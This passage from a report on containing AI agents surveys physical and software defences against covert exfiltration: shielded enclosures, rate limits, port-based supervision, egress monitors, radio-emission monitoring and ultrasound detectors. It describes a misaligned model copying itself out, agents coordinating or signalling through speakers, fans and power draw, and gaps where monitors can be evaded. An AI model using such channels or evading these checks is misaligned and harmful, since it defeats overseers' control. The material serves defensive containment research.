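Some of the experts RAND consulted considered such limits extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate work. Their value probably depends on what the developer is protecting. Fifty gigabytes can hold more than 16 million pages of text, so the limit doesn't protect a password or a research idea. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights adds that such ideas are hard to gather in one guarded place, because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

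Limiting an enclave's official link also doesn't restrict signals that bypass it. If the link carried 10,000 bits per second and a video cable leaked 21,600 by radio, as in TEMPEST-LoRa, the limit would cover less than a third of the total. Rate limits and shielding therefore depend on each other. RAND's SL4 tests partly reflect this. Software inside the protected system keeps trying to contact an internet address, but this checks only the network. A human team also looks for "creative exfiltration paths" and could try sound or radio.

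### Spies and misaligned models

Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned AI that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat. But they state that this revision has no measures specific to misaligned AI, because defences against hostile states largely protect against it too. Future versions will probably address it more directly.

This argument works well for shielding, because the physics is the same whoever sends the signal. It is weaker for other parts of the standard. The Red Zone rule bans microphones and cameras, which a spy could use to eavesdrop, but it doesn't name loudspeakers, which an AI model could use to send data. RAND's list does include loudspeakers.

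The layout also puts the strongest shielding around the weights, but code written by the AI runs elsewhere. The standard expects models to write and carry out research experiments, which run outside the Weight Enclaves in restricted environments on the wider network, where shielded racks are optional. The room still keeps radio signals from getting outside, but it doesn't block signals between machines inside it. If a developer wants to stop agents from coordinating, it also needs shielding between their machines.

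### A design for hostile hardware

MIRI has published the most detailed design combining these measures, intended for treaty inspectors. Its example encloses a unit of eight Nvidia racks in sheet metal, with cables, water and air passing through channels that have at least two right-angle bends. More sheet metal separates the racks. A jammer inside the enclosure fills radio frequencies with noise, and the metal keeps that noise from interfering with anything outside.

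A sensor detects signals that shouldn't be there. To keep the jammer's noise from masking them, the jammer can pause at unpredictable moments, or the sensor can subtract the noise, since the inspectors know exactly what the jammer is sending. MIRI cites a test in which ordinary radios reduced known noise by 39 dB this way. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if somebody drills through it from below.

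Inspectors also take apart a random sample of racks. If a fraction p of the racks hide a device, and inspectors always find the device when they take apart a rack that hides one, they will find at least one device in a sample of n racks with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Sampling ten racks gives a 65% chance of discovery if one rack in ten hides a device, but only about 10% if one in a hundred does.

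MIRI puts the parts at $35,000 to $150,000 per unit, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the eight racks. It therefore claims that the defences would cost less than 1% of the price of the monitored hardware. The estimate leaves out guards and inspections, and taking ten racks apart could destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars. The cost of the power filters is uncertain because manufacturers mostly make them to order.

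Nobody has built the design. MIRI expects the parties to an agreement would want to build a prototype and have a team attack it before relying on the design. Until that happens, the leak rate and the price are forecasts. A company that contains an agent on its own hardware could leave out the glass plates and probably the teardowns, because it has no reason to plant transmitters in its own servers. It would still need the enclosure and the filters.

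### When the agent needs the part

These measures all suit a server, which can work inside a locked metal box, but a voice agent needs a speaker and microphone, and a robot needs motors. Taken literally, the SL5 Standard doesn't allow a voice agent to run a protected model, because the agent's microphone can't be inside a Red Zone and equipment outside a Red Zone can't have a network path to the model. The standard is written this way because it mainly serves companies that use their best models for internal research.

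If a device has to stay, the operator can keep the model from controlling it directly. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a system for containing dangerous AI models in which the model can reach a device only through a "port". Each port gives access to one device, which can be a motor or other industrial equipment. Supervising software on separate processors examines every request, logs it, and passes it on only if it seems reasonable.

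How much this helps depends on what a port accepts. A port that takes only a song name or a target position leaves little room for a hidden signal, but one that forwards any audio file only records what the agent played. The model must also reach its GPUs through a port, but even approved calculations change how much power a GPU draws, and MagWhisper used this effect to send data. *Guillotine* therefore complements shielding but does not replace it.

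A shielded room avoids the conflict because it controls the agent's surroundings and leaves the agent intact. A tester can let a voice agent talk freely in a room with no phones or other voice-controlled devices, where only the tester can hear it. The agent can still pass information out through the tester, though much less than a phone could record. RAND also assumes that people can carry out little information when it lets engineers work freely with weights in an isolated room. People can't memorise much of a model, but they can easily remember a diagnosis or a short password.

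The protection ends when the product leaves the room. The table below gives a rough judgement of which measures can stay in place after that, though individual products will differ.

| Measure | Shielded test room | Voice agent at home | Robot in a factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the speaker and microphone | Only if the test doesn't need them | No | Yes, if nobody has to talk to it |
| Keep phones and watches away | Yes | No | Within a marked area |
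| Filter out sound above 18 kHz | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has a speaker |
| Separate or filter the power | Yes | Rarely worth the cost | Possible while it is plugged in |
| Shield the room | Yes | No | Only for a fixed, enclosed machine |
| Accept only narrow requests from the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the task allows it |

A factory can take more of these measures than a home because it has one owner, who can set rules for everyone in the building. A robot arm in an enclosed cell might work without a radio, and a solid screen around the cell would block the camera view that Chan and colleagues' method needs. A mobile robot is harder to isolate because it may need a radio link so that people can direct it or stop it in an emergency. Shielding that blocked a covert signal could also block the stop command.

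At home, the remaining measures are mostly ones the manufacturer has to build into the product, such as the filter, the fixed voice and the narrow requests, because a family can't reasonably ban phones from its kitchen. Jamming isn't a realistic substitute. MIRI suggests that the metal enclosure in its design may help resolve the legal issues around radio jamming, but a kitchen has no such enclosure, and ultrasonic jamming disturbed the phone's gyroscope in Guri's test.

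A test in a shielded room also can't show that the agent is safe to use without the shielding. The agent may send no signals there only because it has found no receiver, and a home has phones, smart speakers and perhaps other agents that could receive them. A more realistic test would put such devices in the shielded room and give the agent the same speaker and software that customers will get.

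## Monitoring what an agent emits and receives

An operator who can't remove an agent's speaker or motors can still monitor how the agent uses them, but the usual logs don't help much. If a voice agent plays an audio file that contains a near-ultrasonic message, the text log shows the file's name, and the network log has no record of the message because it traveled as sound. If the agent signals by running code that speeds up a fan, the log shows only that a program ran.

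Incoming signals are just as hard to detect. The transcript of an ultrasonic command contains the attacker's words but doesn't show whether anyone in the room spoke them, and an audio-language model may not produce a transcript.

### What a monitor would have to record

| Record | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The signal sent to the speaker | Inaudible tones, data tones, spoken commands to other devices | Noise from fans and other parts |
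| The signal from the agent's microphone, before speech recognition | Traces of hidden commands | Frequencies that the microphone filters out |
| Sound from a separate microphone | Sound from any device in the room | Radio signals and magnetic fields |
| Motor commands | Unusual paths or timing | Movements that differ from the commands |
| The robot's position or sound, from a sensor it doesn't control | Movements that the commands don't explain | Information in the choice of task |

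Sound recordings need a high enough sampling rate to capture near-ultrasound. A digital recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so one made at 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech recognition, contains nothing above 8 kHz. A rate of 44,100 samples a second is enough, but one microphone then produces about 7.6 gigabytes a day. Compression would shrink the files but often removes the near-ultrasound.

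Detection also depends on the microphone. When Ling and colleagues tried to record near-ultrasound on three devices, two of them filtered it out. A detector that relied on those microphones would have no signal to detect, even if the hidden command got through.

### Checking files before they leave

Alfredo Metere's *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (May 2026) describes a checkpoint for everything an agent sends out. Metere works for Enclawed, which makes the software the paper tests.

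Text passes through stages that strip invisible characters, flag strings that look like encoded data, standardise the wording and control the timing. Sound passes through a filter that removes frequencies below 20 Hz and above 20 kHz, along with any tone much fainter than the loudest one.

The filter cannot block data encoded as audible tones without removing frequencies that speech and music need. Metere also argues that no classifier can reliably tell such tones from real audio by their content, because a careful sender can imitate whatever pattern the classifier looks for, and ordinary music would trigger too many false alarms.

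The design therefore relies on where a file came from. When the system starts, an auditor fixes a list of trusted cryptographic keys and the kinds of media they may sign, such as synthesised speech. A file with a valid signature passes unchanged, and any other file goes through the filter. The operator can also block unsigned audio completely. The signature covers the exact contents, so an agent can't alter a file after a trusted program has signed it.

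Signing would suit a voice agent with a fixed synthesiser, since the synthesiser could sign its speech and the monitor would treat any other audio as suspect. But the synthesiser would also sign harmful speech, such as "unlock the front door" spoken to a nearby smart speaker. An attacker who took over a trusted program could get it to sign anything until the program restarted.

To test the monitor, Metere wrote fifteen programs that hide data and a decoder for each. The measure of what got through is the mutual information between the bits sent and the bits decoded:

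I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

- X is the bit sent, and Y is the bit decoded.
- p(x,y) is how often each pair of values occurs together, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each value occurs overall.

The result is 1 bit if ones and zeros are equally common and the decoder is always right, and 0 if the decoder's output is independent of the message.

With every stage of the monitor switched on, the capacity of fourteen of the fifteen channels fell to zero. The decoder's accuracy fell from 100% to 52.7% for ultrasound and from 99.4% to 51.1% for very faint tones; guessing would score 50% on either. The remaining channel, which varies the overall brightness of images, can still carry up to 3 bits per image. The monitor's default settings avoid altering legitimate messages. Under those settings, four text channels still carried all their data, although the monitor flagged every attempt.

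The zeros apply only to the encoders and decoders in the test. Metere concedes that a sender who hid data slightly less faintly in an image would get past the default filter. The sound filter keeps frequencies up to 20 kHz, which matters for voice agents because advertising beacons between 18 and 20 kHz would pass unless they were very faint. Metere reports that the filter also destroyed the audible data tones in the tests, but gives no figures and doesn't claim that this would always work. An agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

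The monitor checks files and messages, not physical signals in the room. It would cover a loudspeaker only if the operator routed all sound through it, and it can't stop signals from fans or video cables. It is also designed for an attacker who controls the agent but not the computer running it.

### Checking an agent by its radio emissions

That last assumption may fail, since several agents gained administrator rights in 2026, and an intruder with those rights can forge the computer's logs. *ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the monitor outside the computer. It uses accidental radio emissions, which emanations security normally tries to suppress, to detect that someone has hijacked an agent's workflow by adding, skipping or swapping steps.

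The method relies on each step, such as querying a database or compressing a file, taking several seconds and using the processor, memory and disk in its own pattern. Two radio receivers about 2 centimetres from the computer pick up the emissions. The system cuts the recordings into half-second windows, reduces each window to 320 measurements and corrects for temperature. A classifier trained on labelled examples then decides whether the recording looks like an attack. The equipment costs about $1,500.

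The main test used 11,800 recordings, of which 1,650 were attacks. ClawGuard caught every attack and raised false alarms on 1.16% of the normal recordings.

Gan and colleagues then surveyed the radio spectrum and found that one of the two frequencies they had used partly reflected how the operating system adjusted the processor's speed, rather than the work itself. They chose better frequencies and collected new recordings from the laptop. The system caught 90.3% of attacks but correctly cleared only 70% of the background recordings. The new recordings covered attacks and idle periods but none of the 16 ordinary tasks in the original collection, so they don't show how well the system distinguishes an attack from normal work at these frequencies. Only 14 of the 22 kinds of attack had usable data.

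The second result is the better guide to how the system would perform in use, though it may still overstate performance. The tests used the computer's own event records to find the active part of each recording, whereas a real deployment would need a separate, trusted schedule. Both main results come from a laptop, and Gan and colleagues expect to need to recalibrate for other machines and other days. They haven't tested the full comparison of planned and observed steps on a large scale, and they acknowledge that an attack with the same emissions as normal work could escape detection.

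ClawGuard looks for unexpected work and doesn't try to decode hidden messages. It might detect a program that signals by varying memory or processor load, because that is unexpected work, but nobody has tested this.

### Detectors for ultrasound in a room

*SoniControl* (Zeppelzauer, Ringot and Taurer, 2018) describes a phone app that detects near-ultrasonic signals. The app learns the normal background sound over several seconds and raises an alert when the high frequencies change and stay changed. It can then jam the signal or try to take exclusive control of the phone's microphone so other apps can't listen. The app detected four commercial systems, including Lisnr and SilverPush, but the paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Jamming failed when the sender was too loud.

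*FOCUS* (Hellemans, Rabbani and colleagues, 2022) measured how far a detector can be from a laptop and still pick up the tones it plays. The laptop played steady tones in a 4.5 by 3.5 metre room with normal background noise, and the detectors were a cheap Arduino circuit board, a Raspberry Pi with a USB microphone, and a smartphone. The table gives the greatest distance at which each detector worked reliably above the laptop, the most favourable position.

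| Tone and laptop volume | Arduino | Raspberry Pi | Smartphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 kHz, full | 40 cm | Over 200 cm | Over 200 cm |
| 17 kHz, quarter | 10 cm | 60 cm | Over 200 cm |
| 20 kHz, full | 60 cm | Over 200 cm | Over 200 cm |
| 20 kHz, quarter | Under 1 cm | 20 cm | Over 200 cm |

The phone's range for the quiet 20 kHz tone fell to 80 centimetres beside the laptop and 110 centimetres in front of it. A steady tone is probably also easier to detect than a short burst of data. So a single detector might cover a desk but miss a quiet signal elsewhere in the room.

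Hellemans and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate either. They visited 30 websites and got one detection, from a video, but couldn't tell whether it was a beacon. Guri points out that power supplies and other electronics also emit ultrasound, which can cause the same uncertainty.

There are better figures for detectors that check a microphone's recordings for hidden commands. *Learning Normality is Enough* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes NormDetect, which is trained only on normal speech and so doesn't need examples of attacks. On 383,320 samples from 24 devices, its equal error rate averaged 2.23%. This is the error rate at the setting where the detector misses the same share of attacks as it wrongly flags of normal recordings. *MicGuard* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) covers laser and electromagnetic attacks as well as ultrasound. Across 16 devices, its detector had on average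 a 98% chance of rating a random attack as more suspicious than a random normal recording.

A detector's error rate on one set of recordings may not hold for another. *Void*, which detects replayed voices, had an equal error rate of 0.3% on one set and 11.6% on another.

### Why most alarms would be false

As with the AudioHijack detector, most alarms are false if real signals are rare enough. The share of alarms that are correct is

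s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

- r is the share of cases that contain a real signal.
- s is the share of real signals that the detector catches.
- f is the share of harmless cases that set it off.

The table applies ClawGuard's better result (s = 100%, f = 1.16%) to 10,000 tasks. The first row uses the proportion of attacks in the test. The other rows use illustrative proportions, because nobody knows how often real hijackings happen.

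| Real attacks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 7, as in the test | 1,398 | 100 | 93% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 115 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 116 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 116 | 0.9% |

In the last row, someone has to investigate 117 alarms to find one attack, and may well stop looking carefully before reaching it. The false-alarm rate would have to be more than a hundred times lower, about 0.01%, for half the alarms to be correct. At the 30% rate from ClawGuard's second set of recordings, there would be about 3,000 false alarms.

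Continuous monitoring makes this worse. A room monitor that decides once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day, so even a 0.01% false-alarm rate would produce about nine false alarms a day. A check on spoken commands runs much less often. At NormDetect's false-alarm rate of 2.23%, a household that gives 50 commands a day would get about one false alarm a day, which is tolerable if the assistant responds by asking for confirmation on a phone.

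### The privacy cost at home

A microphone that monitors a kitchen for hidden signals also picks up everything the family and its visitors say. If the monitor stores all of it, anyone who breaks into the archive gets months of private conversation. For most families, that is probably a bigger risk than a covert signal from their voice agent, since no such signal is publicly known. The problem is smaller in a laboratory, which can record everything in a dedicated test room and tell the staff about it.

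Processing sound on the device removes much of this privacy risk. SoniControl filters out audible frequencies before analysing the sound, and it stores the time and place of each detection on the phone. The Arduino detector in FOCUS doesn't need a recording, since it only counts how often the sound crosses a threshold in a tenth of a second. But these methods leave little evidence, so an investigator can't later work out what a signal contained. A monitor could save only the high frequencies from around the time of each alarm, which would preserve more evidence but very little intelligible speech.

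None of this helps with audible signals, such as spoken commands to other devices. Detecting those in the room means analysing the same frequencies as the family's conversation. The manufacturer could instead log only what the agent plays through its speaker, which would leave out the family's voices, although the agent's replies might still reveal an appointment or a diagnosis.

The family also has to trust the detector. An app that listens for beacons needs the same microphone permission as an app that uses beacons to track people. To show how easily a detector could become a tracker, Hellemans and colleagues made their FOCUS phone app send the phone's number and unique hardware identifier to an online database whenever it detected ultrasound. SoniControl's source code is public, so outsiders can at least check what it does with the sound.
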